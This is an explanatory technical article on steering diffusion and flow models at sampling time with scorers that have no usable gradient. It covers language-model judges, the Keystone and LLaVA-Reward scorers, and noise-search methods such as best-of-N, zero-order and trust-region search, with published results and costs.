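# Steering diffusion models at sampling time with scores that cannot be differentiated, and how the search can exploit the scorer

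## How diffusion models generate, and what steering them means

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images, videos, molecules or text by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Steering such a model at sampling time means influencing its output as it runs, without changing its trained weights. In the simplest method, best-of-N, a user generates N candidates, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. More elaborate methods intervene while the candidates are still partly noise. The practice also appears in the literature under the names inference-time alignment, test-time scaling and reward-guided generation. The scores can come from almost anything that can rate an output, including a language model, a web service, a person or a physics program. This freedom is the approach's main attraction, but it also causes problems, because a search for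 high scores finds outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly along with good ones.

### From noise to an image

Generation runs a corruption process backwards. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, begin from a forward process that gradually turns data into noise, and define the model as a process that travels the other way through the same intermediate stages. The forward half needs no learning. Take a photograph, call its pixel values $x_0$, and mix in random values. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the result at noise level $t$ as

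$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of independent draws from a bell curve, one for each pixel value, and $\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from 1 (clean picture) to nearly 0 (pure noise). Many other papers write it as $\bar\alpha_t$. During training, the network receives $x_t$ and $t$, plus the prompt if it is a text-to-image model, and learns to predict $\epsilon$.

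A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture. Write $\hat\epsilon$ for the network's estimate and solve the mixing formula for the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

This is the preview, the model's estimate of the finished output part-way through denoising. For a perfectly trained network it equals the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to $x_t$. Early previews are therefore blurry, because almost any picture is compatible with near-pure noise. Steering methods lean on previews heavily: a scorer built for finished pictures can make little of a noisy array, but it can rate a preview. (Many image models work on a compressed array instead of on pixels, and then a decoder has to turn the preview into pixels first.)

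One denoising step goes from $x_t$ to the slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t z$$

The sampler forms the preview, then adds back less noise than it removed. Most of that noise is the network's estimate $\hat\epsilon$, and the rest is a fresh random array $z$ scaled by $\sigma_t$. Repeating this step until $t=0$ produces the picture, with broad structure settling before fine detail.

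Flow models, or flow-matching models, do the same thing with a slightly different parametrisation. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) gives the usual one, in which data and noise mix along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns the velocity $v = \epsilon - x$. The sampler starts at $t=1$ and follows the learned velocity back to $t=0$. The preview is $\hat{x} = x_t - t\,v$, the point the sample would reach if it kept its current velocity all the way to $t=0$.

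Every step runs the network at least once, so the field measures compute by the number of function evaluations (NFE). In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use 250 evaluations per picture in their basic set-up, before any search. They note that adding denoising steps stops helping after a few dozen. This is part of the case for search, because extra computing power has to go to something other than more steps.

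### Where the randomness enters

Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ at every step makes the sampler deterministic. The only remaining randomness is in the source noise, the array from which generation starts, so the same source noise, prompt and settings always give the same picture. Song and colleagues found that pictures generated from the same source noise share high-level features even when the number of steps differs. Searching over source noises is therefore a way to search over the pictures the sampler can generate.

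When $\sigma_t$ is above zero, the sampler is stochastic because it draws a fresh $z$ at each step. Two runs from identical source noise therefore diverge, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) states. Flow models are usually run deterministically, but a standard conversion makes them stochastic. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gives the resulting update rule.

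In the idealised mathematics, both samplers produce the same distribution of samples at every noise level, so neither makes better pictures. With a deterministic sampler, a search can vary only the source noise, but with a stochastic one it can also draw several versions of $z$ at each step, look at the previews they lead to and continue from the ones that score well.

### The same idea for text

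The most common diffusion models for text hide words, because text has no pixel values to blur. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial aimed partly at protein design, describes this masked version. Generation starts from a sequence with the same placeholder, a mask, in every position. At each step, the network gives each masked position a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. Some masked positions are then filled with tokens drawn from those probabilities, and the rest stay masked. On an evenly spaced schedule with ten steps left, about one masked position in ten is filled. Filled positions don't change. The preview here is the text so far plus the network's current predictions for the masked positions. The starting sequence is always the same, so there is no source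 noise to search over, and all the randomness comes from the draws at each step. The tutorial applies the same scheme to protein, RNA and DNA sequences.

### Scorers, and what it means that one has no gradient

A scorer is any function that takes an output, usually with its prompt, and returns a number or a choice. Ma and colleagues call it a verifier, and most other papers call it a reward. Some scorers are reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings or preferences. Others are judges, meaning language models or vision-language models that answer a question about the output in words.

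A scorer is differentiable if one can compute, for every pixel, how fast the score would change as that pixel grew slightly brighter. Those rates of change together form the gradient, which points in the direction of a better score. Many useful scorers offer nothing of the kind:

- A vision-language model behind a commercial interface is a neural network, so a gradient exists inside it, but the customer receives only the answer. Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, used such services as scorers.
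- A person picking the best of several pictures, which Yeh and colleagues also tried, returns a choice and no derivative.
- A molecular docking program estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein by simulating the fit. Uehara and colleagues mention AutoDock Vina, which is fast, and Glide, which is more accurate and slower.
- The size of an image file after compression is a whole number of bytes. Nudge one pixel by a hair and the size usually stays put, then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

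Black-box steering uses only a scorer's output, so it can treat all of these scorers the same way. But some take far more effort to use than others. Measuring file size takes almost no computation, while a person gets tired, so a method that needs several hundred scores for one picture is of little use with a human scorer.

Papers use "black box" for two different situations. Often only the scorer is closed. The generator runs on the user's own machine, and the method may read previews, replace the noise at any step, or copy a promising half-finished sample and drop a poor one. In other cases the generator is closed too. If it still accepts a source noise, a method can search over that noise and inspect the finished outputs. If it accepts only a prompt, a method can do little more than rerun or reword the prompt and choose among the results. A method described as gradient-free or black-box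 may still need full access to the generator's internals, so it may not work on a commercial image service.

### Two goals under one name

Given a scorer $r$, there are two things one might want. One is the output with the highest score, the $x$ that maximises $r(x)$. The other is a sample from the tilted distribution, the model's own distribution reweighted in favour of high scores:

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

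Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the unsteered model produces $x$, $\propto$ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the pull. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, restate the standard result that the tilted distribution is the only distribution $q$ that maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$. This divergence measures how far $q$ departs from $p$ and is zero when they coincide, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps the tilted distribution closer to the unsteered model.

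Suppose a model can produce only three outputs. A is ordinary, with probability 60% and a score of 5. B is good, with probability 39% and a score of 6. C is strange and rare, with probability 1% and a score of 8. With $\lambda = 1$ and A as the reference, B's one-point lead multiplies its weight by $e \approx 2.7$, and C's three-point lead multiplies its weight by $e^3 \approx 20$. The weights become 0.60, 1.06 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 32%, 57% and 11%. The same calculation works for other values of $\lambda$.

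| Setting | A (score 5) | B (score 6) | C (score 8) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 5.42 |
| λ = 10 | 57.4% | 41.3% | 1.3% | 5.45 |
| λ = 1 | 32.2% | 57.0% | 10.8% | 5.89 |
| λ = 0.5 | 8.0% | 38.3% | 53.7% | 6.99 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 7.97 |
| Pure maximisation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.00 |

A large $\lambda$ leaves the model's distribution nearly unchanged, and as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring output. As $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.25, the typical output changes from B to C. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether C deserves its score of 8. $\lambda$ is measured in units of score. A lead of $\lambda$ points multiplies the odds by $e$, so a value tuned for a ten-point scale has a different effect on a hundred-point one. An output with zero probability under the base model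 keeps zero probability at any $\lambda$, whatever its score.

Notation differs between papers in ways that can mislead. Uehara and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the $\lambda$ in the formula above, and Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, write $\beta$. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, and *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also use $\lambda$, but they multiply the score by it, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger steering.

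Confusing sampling with maximising is more serious than confusing the letters. Hwang and colleagues define their target as the tilted distribution, but their main result is a higher score than the best rival method at a twentieth of the compute, which they say doesn't reduce image quality. A higher mean score is the right measure for a maximiser, but it can mean that a sampler has missed its target. In the table, a method aiming at $\lambda = 1$ should average 5.89, so one that averages 7.97 has badly overshot, even though a ranking by score would place it higher. Sampling exactly from the target is often infeasible anyway. Moitra and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can sample even approximately from the tilted distribution for some very simple scorers, ones that penalise the squared value of a single linear measurement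 of the output. Practical methods settle for rougher approximations.

Another possible target is the base model's distribution restricted to outputs that score above a threshold. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses this target, because plain maximisation can ruin fidelity and diversity. With a threshold of 6 in the example, A is excluded, B gets 97.5% of the probability and C gets 2.5%. Among outputs above the threshold, a higher score adds no probability, however extreme it is.

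### What the alternatives need and cost

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more common. It needs a training run and, as Singhal and colleagues point out, ties the model to one scorer, but afterwards each output takes no more computation than before. Some versions, including two that Yeh and colleagues list, don't need the scorer's gradient. Gradient guidance works without changing the weights, nudging the sample at each denoising step in the direction that raises the preview's score. This requires a differentiable scorer, data that can vary continuously (so ordinary guidance does not carry over to masked text), and an extra backward pass through both networks at every step. Hwang and colleagues argue that the nudges also push half-finished samples out of the region on which the model trained, which degrades the picture. Ma and colleagues judge that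 a more thorough variant, which traces the gradient through the entire sampling run back to the source noise, usually takes too much time and memory. Black-box steering needs only the scores themselves and can switch scorers between pictures, but it must repeat the search for every output. In one configuration, Yeh and colleagues needed five minutes per picture on a single consumer graphics card, comparing 16 candidate noises at each of 16 steps. The search also takes longer when high-scoring outputs are rarer. Independent draws from the three-output model would produce C about once in a hundred tries, and an output with a probability of one in a million would take about a million tries.

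## Turning a language model's judgement into a score

A language model answers in words, but a search has to rank candidates, so the answer is converted into a number. The designer chooses the judge's inputs, the question and the conversion method. The inputs always include an image, either finished or a preview, and usually the prompt. They sometimes include a second candidate or a description of what the image is for. The question and the conversion method determine how often candidates tie, how much the score varies when the same image is scored again, and how much compute each score takes.

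### The probability of "yes"

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. VQAScore, a common scorer for text-to-image work, uses one of these probabilities as its score. *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) runs it with the question "Does this figure show 'prompt'? Please answer yes or no", with the prompt filled in, and the score is the probability of "Yes". Two images that would both get a written "yes" may score 0.91 and 0.88, so the search can still rank them. Exact ties are rare, and the same image gets essentially the same score every time because the model doesn't sample an answer.

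One number has to cover the whole prompt, though. If the prompt asks for three red apples to the left of a blue bowl, a score of 0.6 could reflect doubt about the count, the colours or the arrangement. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which commercial interfaces don't always give. For three large models accessed through such an interface, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fan and colleagues had each model write its probabilities as whole numbers from 0 to 100, and ties reappeared in 5% to 20% of image pairs.

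### Ratings out of 100

Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rate each image from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, then averaged the five ratings. They used this grader only to check the results of searches guided by other scorers, but the same format can guide a search. Averaging can hide a low rating on one criterion. An image that leaves out half of what the prompt asks for might get 40 for accuracy and 95 for everything else, which averages 84, about the same as the 84.29 average for images that Ma and colleagues generated without any search.

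A judge scoring on a hundred-point scale can also use so few of the available values that many answers tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four text answers to each of 5,000 prompts and used only about 20 distinct values. Two answers to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time, and for 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top rating. Best-of-N then has to choose among the top-rated answers at random. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same rating, the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.74, against 0.90 for a perfect choice. In the experiment, choosing by rating captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over random choice.

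Across the whole data set, those ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of this agreement arose because some prompts get worse answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected that. Within a single prompt the correlation fell to 0.27, and best-of-N only compares candidates for the same prompt. A judge's overall agreement with people can therefore be a poor guide to its value in a search. The choice of judge model also makes a large difference. On a sample of 500 prompts, ratings from GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible improvement and ratings from Llama-3.3-70B captured 19%.

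Written ratings can also vary at random, because language models usually sample their words. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls this randomness) to zero removes most of the variation, and Landesberg did so. At higher temperatures, one can average several ratings of the same image. If the errors are independent, averaging four ratings halves the typical error but takes four times the computation. The error matters most when it is large relative to the differences between candidates. If four images differ by two points and each rating varies randomly by five, best-of-4 mostly selects an image whose rating happened to be too high.

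### Choosing between candidates

Asking which of two candidates is better avoids most ties. Landesberg gave GPT-5 the same 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. Ties fell from 59.8% with ratings to 3.9% with direct comparison, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21% to 61%. (The sample included 500 easy pairs, which make both figures look better.) When the ratings tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 almost always chose an answer in direct comparison, and its choice was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that its ratings did not show.

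The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, however, from six for four candidates to 120 for sixteen. When Landesberg compared every pair among four answers and accounted for the tokens used, comparison did worse than rating, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. A choice between two candidates also doesn't record how much better the winner was, so the search treats narrow and large wins the same.

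Allowing a judge to declare a tie can lower its accuracy. In *GenArena* (2026), an image judge with that option declared a tie in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. Forcing it to choose raised its accuracy on those cases by 29 points, to 83.9%. The order of presentation also matters. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports that a small vision-language judge, with 4 billion parameters, picked the first-listed image in 48.8% of calls. The judge barely beat random choice and did worse than CLIP, a much simpler network that measures how well an image matches a caption. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of calls. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with a six-point comparison scale.

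A model that chooses poorly also limits how much extra candidates help. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a vision-language model picked a correct image for 58.8% of prompts when choosing from 16 candidates and for 60.3% when choosing from 32.

### Gemini, GPT-4 Turbo and a person as choosers

Yeh and colleagues used a judge of this kind during denoising. They gave Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-4 Turbo one of four roles: a teacher, a concept artist, a researcher or a journalist who needs a picture for a stated purpose. At each step, their method tried 16 different noise arrays. The judge compared the image from each array with the image the sampler would have produced without it, wrote out its reasoning and chose one. A candidate scored +0.5 if the judge chose it and −0.5 if not, and the method used these scores to build the next step's noise. With 32 steps, each picture required about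 500 comparisons. Because there are only two possible scores, the search cannot tell which candidates are better at a step where all 16 win or all 16 lose.

Yeh and colleagues tested 16 steered pictures, one for each combination of two judges, two image generators and four roles. They used PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated images, to score how well each picture matched a phrase such as "For education". Fourteen of the 16 scored higher than the unsteered picture.

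All the pictures from one generator started from the same prompt and source noise, so the 16 comparisons rest on just two unsteered pictures. If either happened to be poor, its eight comparisons would all tend to favour the steered pictures. Luck alone could therefore produce a result this good more often than the roughly once in 500 tries expected if the comparisons were independent. The gains were also small, between 0.0007 and 0.0079. In another of the paper's tests, PickScore had a standard deviation of 0.008 across ordinary unsteered pictures.

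The published scores also allow a harder test, which is whether the role made any difference. If it did, the teacher's picture should score higher than the artist's on "For education". Only 6 of the 16 pictures scored highest in their group of four on their own role's phrase, and chance would give 4. The judges may have steered towards generally more appealing pictures, or towards something PickScore measures badly. The experiment shows that the method can run from start to finish using only a commercial model's choices, but it gives almost no evidence that the results suit the stated purpose.

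A later run used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Yeh and colleagues had found that judges were more accurate at picking one image from two than eight from sixteen, so they sorted the candidates by pairwise comparison. Two passes of Quicksort found roughly the best eight in about 32 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. These eight scored +1 and the rest −1. All eight pictures from this run scored higher than the unsteered ones on PickScore, though some only barely. For the journalist, the PickScore preference was split 32.7% for the unsteered picture, 33.1% for GPT-4o's and 34.2% for Gemini's.

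One author also took the role of scorer, steering a picture towards a reference photograph of a cat by picking the closest of 16 images in each round. The chosen image scored +1 and the others −1. After ten rounds, similarity to the reference, measured with an image-recognition network, had reached 0.708. The starting value is 0.594 in the text, but a figure caption lists 0.622 for the unsteered picture. This was one picture, steered by a person who had helped design the method, so the result shows only that someone can operate the interface. That person had to look at up to 160 images to produce it.

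### Why previews are hard to judge

Yeh and colleagues gave their judges clean images by running the sampler to completion from every candidate, which takes many extra network evaluations. The one-step preview needs no extra evaluations, but it is blurry early in denoising. Most reward models were trained on finished images, and Fan and colleagues argue that these models' scores depend on texture, edges and fine detail, which early previews lack. But a preview one-fifth of the way through denoising often shows how many objects there will be and where, so it might be enough for a judge that is asked only about layout.

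Fan and colleagues tested this in two parts with the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts specify objects, counts, colours and positions. An object detector checks whether each finished image matches its prompt.

The first part tested when the outcome is decided, using a stochastic sampler with ten steps. Each group contained six copies of a half-finished image that differed only in the random noise at one step. All later noise was identical, so any difference between the finished images came from that step. Changing the noise at step 1 produced a mixture of correct and incorrect images in 29 of 40 groups, and changing it at step 2 did so in 26. For steps 3 to 7, it did so in no more than 17. This supports the claim that early steps matter most, although 17 of 40 is still a sizeable share of groups in which a later step affected the outcome.

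The second part tests how early in sampling a judge can tell which candidates will end up correct. The judge scores previews of two candidates for the same prompt, one that will end up correct and one that won't. The table shows the fraction of pairs in which the judge scores the correct one higher at step 8 of 40, with finished images for comparison. Guessing gives 0.50. ImageReward and HPSv2.1 are reward models.

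| Judge | Two objects, step 8 | Counting, step 8 | Colours, step 8 | Position, step 8 | Counting, finished | Position, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| VQAScore | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

ImageReward's accuracy on counts is close to chance at step 8, and HPSv2.1 can't score position accurately even from a finished image. Keystone scores counts and positions better from the blurry preview than either reward model does from the finished image, but it is weakest on colour. These figures come from the prompts on which Fan and colleagues tuned their settings. On the separate test prompts, Keystone's accuracy at step 8 was 0.84 for counting and 0.79 for position, well above HPSv2.1 (0.73 and 0.53) and ImageReward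 (0.61 and 0.54).

### Separate questions and the lowest answer

Keystone replaces the single question about the prompt with several narrow ones. Its judge is Jev, a commercial model that answers a set of questions about an image in one call and returns a probability for each allowed answer. The questions depend on what the prompt specifies:

- For objects, Keystone asks whether there is at least one of each.
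- For counts, it asks whether there are exactly $n$, and also whether there are $n+1$ or more, to which the answer should be no.
- For colours, it asks whether the object has the right one. When a prompt gives different colours to different objects, the judge also picks each object's colour from a list.
- For positions, it asks whether one object is, say, left of the other, and has the judge draw a box around each so that software can compare their locations.

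GenEval supplies these specifications with its prompts. For other benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts them from the prompt. It recovered every detail for 546 of GenEval's 553 test prompts.

The score is the lowest probability of a right answer. If $p_q$ is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer to question $q$, then

$$s(x) = \min_q\, p_q$$

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four bananas", and the judge gives 0.9 to "exactly four" and 0.3 to "five or more". The right answer to the second question is no, with probability 0.7, so the image scores 0.7. Unlike an average, the minimum doesn't let a perfect dog make up for a missing bench. The drawback is that one mistaken answer can sink a good image. Colour attribution applies the same rule to each object's presence and its colour choice. Position prompts use a blend:

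$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(y + p\,\sigma\big(10(m-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the lowest yes-or-no probability, $p$ is the lower of the two objects' presence probabilities, $m$ measures how clearly the boxes satisfy the required relation, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result varies continuously, so ties are uncommon.

Fan and colleagues used the score in two searches. Adaptive search runs one candidate to step 16 and finishes it if the preview scores at least 0.85. Otherwise it runs five more to the same step and finishes the best of the six. Pruning starts eight candidates, keeps four at step 8 and two at step 16, finishes both and returns the better one. Below, compute is the number of runs of the image generator, and accuracy is the share of images that GenEval's detector passed.

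| Search and scorer | Overall | Position | Counting | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 40 |
| Adaptive search, Keystone | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 73 |
| Best-of-2, VQAScore | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 80 |
| Pruning, Keystone | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 144 |
| Pruning, ImageReward | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 144 |
| Best-of-4, VQAScore | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 160 |
| Best-of-8, Keystone | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 320 |
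| Best-of-8, VQAScore | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 320 |

Pruning by preview matches best-of-8 with the same scorer while using 45% of the generator compute. Choosing among the same eight candidates with GenEval's own detector would reach 0.90, so selection could still improve. The scorer also helps FK steering, a search method by Singhal and colleagues that copies promising half-finished samples and drops poor ones. Replacing ImageReward with Keystone in that method raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.75.

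Most of the gain comes from the judge, not the narrow questions. When Fan and colleagues asked Jev a single question, whether the image showed everything in the prompt, pruning still reached 0.81. The separate questions added about a point overall and six points on position, where they also use the boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, also reached 0.81 answering only the yes-or-no questions.

The position result needs some caution because Keystone compares the boxes using the same geometric rule that GenEval uses to decide whether an image is correct. Other benchmarks give a fairer test, and the gains on them are smaller. Averaged over four image models, pruning beat best-of-4 with the strongest rival scorer by 0.77 to 0.71 on GenEval and by 0.74 to 0.71 on T2I-CompBench, another benchmark of objects and their attributes. On GenAI-Bench, which scores the image against the whole prompt, the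 gain was 0.013. All of these benchmarks use automatic metrics, so the results don't show whether people would agree.

### What a call costs

The count of network evaluations doesn't include calls to the judge. Jev costs about $0.065 per thousand calls, against $1.43 for GPT-5.4 and $1.83 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same yes-or-no questions, and it ranked step-8 previews better than either. Pruning makes 14 calls per image, which cost less than a tenth of a cent in total. The delay is a bigger drawback than the price. The median call took 8.4 seconds. Calls about the same batch of candidates run in parallel, but pruning has three batches, so it waits roughly 25 seconds.

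A search that calls the judge at every step is far slower and more expensive. At the price of the GPT-5.4 calls, the roughly 500 comparisons in the first experiment by Yeh and colleagues would cost about 70 cents per picture. With the same delay per call, the 32 rounds would add four and a half minutes, even if all 16 comparisons in each round ran at once.

### Training a judge to return a number

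Another way to avoid written answers is to replace the model's text output with a network that returns a number. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, building LLaVA-Reward from Phi-3.5-vision, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. The model receives only the image and the prompt. A small added network then combines the model's internal state at the end of the input with the image features and returns a single number. LLaVA-Reward is a cross between a judge and a reward model, since it has a language model's general knowledge of images and text but scores images without written instructions.

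Training used pairs of images for the same prompt, of which people had preferred one. If the model gives the preferred image a score of $s_c$ and the rejected one $s_r$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_c - s_r}{T}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $T$ is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls as the preferred image pulls ahead. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scale has no fixed zero and no natural steps.

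LLaVA-Reward produces almost no ties. On the image-fidelity part of MJ-Bench, a set of image pairs with known winners, its accuracy was 91.2% when Zhou and colleagues ignored ties and 91.1% when they counted ties as errors. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 11.9%. LLaVA-Reward is also fast, at 0.35 seconds per image. Three judges that write out an answer took between 0.85 and 7.01 seconds, and two that use the probability of "yes" took 0.26 and 2.81 seconds.

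As the scorer for FK steering with four samples, LLaVA-Reward raised the GenEval accuracy of the image model Stable Diffusion XL from 0.563 to 0.645. ImageReward, which learned from the same human preferences, raised it to 0.627. On the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two reached 0.622 and 0.613. LLaVA-Reward is a much larger network and draws on more information, and it scored one or two percentage points higher than ImageReward. Most of its advantage on Stable Diffusion XL came from counting, and none came from position. Zhou and colleagues name the training data as the main limit, because the preferences cover images from only a few generators. They warn that the shortage of good data can lead to reward hacking.

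## Searching over the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the source noise fixes the output, so the generator and the scorer together form one function from noise to score:

$$R(z) = r(G(z))$$

Here $z$ is the source noise, $G$ the generator and $r$ the scorer. The goal of the search is to find a $z$ with a high $R(z)$. The only way to get information about $R$ is to try values of $z$, and each trial normally requires a full run of the generator and one call to the scorer. The space is far too large to cover, because $z$ contains 16,384 numbers in the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 65,536 in SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. But similar noises usually produce similar pictures, so it is reasonable to look for a better noise near one that scores well. Search methods differ mainly in how they divide their trials between new random noises and small changes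 to noises that have already scored well.

### Best-of-N and zero-order search

Best-of-N, which many papers call random search, starts each of its N candidates from an independent source noise. All N can run at the same time, and there is nothing to tune. The weakness is that returns diminish as N grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 candidates is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 400 is 3.0 above, so going from 100 to 400 candidates adds only half a standard deviation.

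Ma and colleagues tested zero-order search against best-of-N. The method is meant to improve on best-of-N by starting from one noise and searching outwards. It is called zero-order because it uses the scorer's values and not its derivatives.

1. Draw one source noise, the pivot.
2. Make N variants of it, all at the same small distance from the pivot.
3. Run the generator on each variant and score the outputs.
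4. Make the best variant the new pivot and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Ma and colleagues compared best-of-96 with zero-order search on FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, using the 200 prompts of the DrawBench benchmark. Each search had 2,880 network evaluations, enough for 96 pictures at 30 steps each. Zero-order search made two variants per round. Across four scorers and four metrics, best-of-96 matched or beat zero-order search in 15 of 16 comparisons. With ImageReward as the scorer, the mean ImageReward score was 0.97 without search, 1.50 with zero-order search and 1.58 with best-of-96. Search over Paths, a method that redraws noise part-way through denoising, did about as well as zero-order search. Ma and colleagues explain that a local search has to use its evaluations to improve a start that may have been poor. They had proposed local search partly because staying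 close to one noise should make it slower to find the scorer's mistakes.

Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026) got the opposite ranking in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 400 pictures per prompt, zero-order search reached an ImageReward score of 1.50 and best-of-400 reached 1.44. Their zero-order search began from the best of 20 random noises and made 20 variants per round, which gave it a better start and more choice at each step, though the model and budget also differed.

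Having the true gradient might not help much. On ImageNet, where the model receives an object category instead of a prompt, Ma and colleagues also followed the scorer's gradient back through the whole sampling run. This improved the pictures faster at first but showed no clear advantage with more compute, because each gradient step took about three times as much compute as an ordinary run.

### Why the noise has to keep its length

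The length of a noise array is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Each squared value is 1 on average, so an array of $d$ values has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the length is about 128 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly every draw has a length between 126 and 130, and the generator was trained only on such arrays.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives an array of zeros as an example of problematic starting noise. It is the most probable point under the bell curve, yet random draws almost never come near it. The network can make large errors on such unfamiliar input, and the output then no longer resembles anything the model would normally produce. Noise can also have the right length and still be unusual. An array in which every value is 1 has a length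 of exactly $\sqrt{d}$, but no random draw looks like that. Tang and colleagues therefore also penalise noise with other unusual statistics.

Small random changes make the array longer. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value lengthens it by about 0.5%, and after 20 such steps it is about 10% too long. One remedy is to rescale the array after each step. Another is to shrink the old noise before adding the new:

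$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta}\,z + \sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. The update keeps the noise at its typical length for any $\beta$. When $\beta$ is close to 1, the result is nearly a fresh draw, so a local search with very large steps is close to best-of-N.

Schweiger and colleagues shifted the values of a noise array by random amounts from a range of a given width. When they shifted every value, the pictures contained visible noise beyond a width of about 1.6. When they shifted only about one value in twenty, the pictures stayed coherent up to a width of 6.4. The visible noise likely appears because large shifts make the array too long. Without rescaling, a width of 1.6 applied to every value makes the array about 10% longer, and a width of 6.4 applied to one value in twenty makes it about 8% longer. The sampler removes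 roughly the amount of noise in an unshifted array, so some of the surplus may stay in the picture.

### Trust-region search

Zero-order search has one pivot and a fixed step size. Trust-region search, the main method of Schweiger and colleagues, keeps several centres and adjusts the step size around each. A trust region is the neighbourhood of a centre in which the search makes changes, here a cube with side length $\ell$.

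1. Spend 20% of the budget on independent random noises. Take the $k$ best as centres and give each a cube with a side of 0.8.
2. Around each centre, propose new candidates by shifting some of its values by random amounts within the cube. For each candidate, first draw a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, then use it to decide, value by value, which ones change.
3. Generate and score the whole batch of candidates.
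4. Adjust the cubes. After three successes in a row, meaning candidates that beat the region's best score so far, multiply its side by 1.5, up to 2.4. After three failures in a row, divide it by 1.5, down to 0.05. If a region keeps failing at the minimum size, reset its side length.
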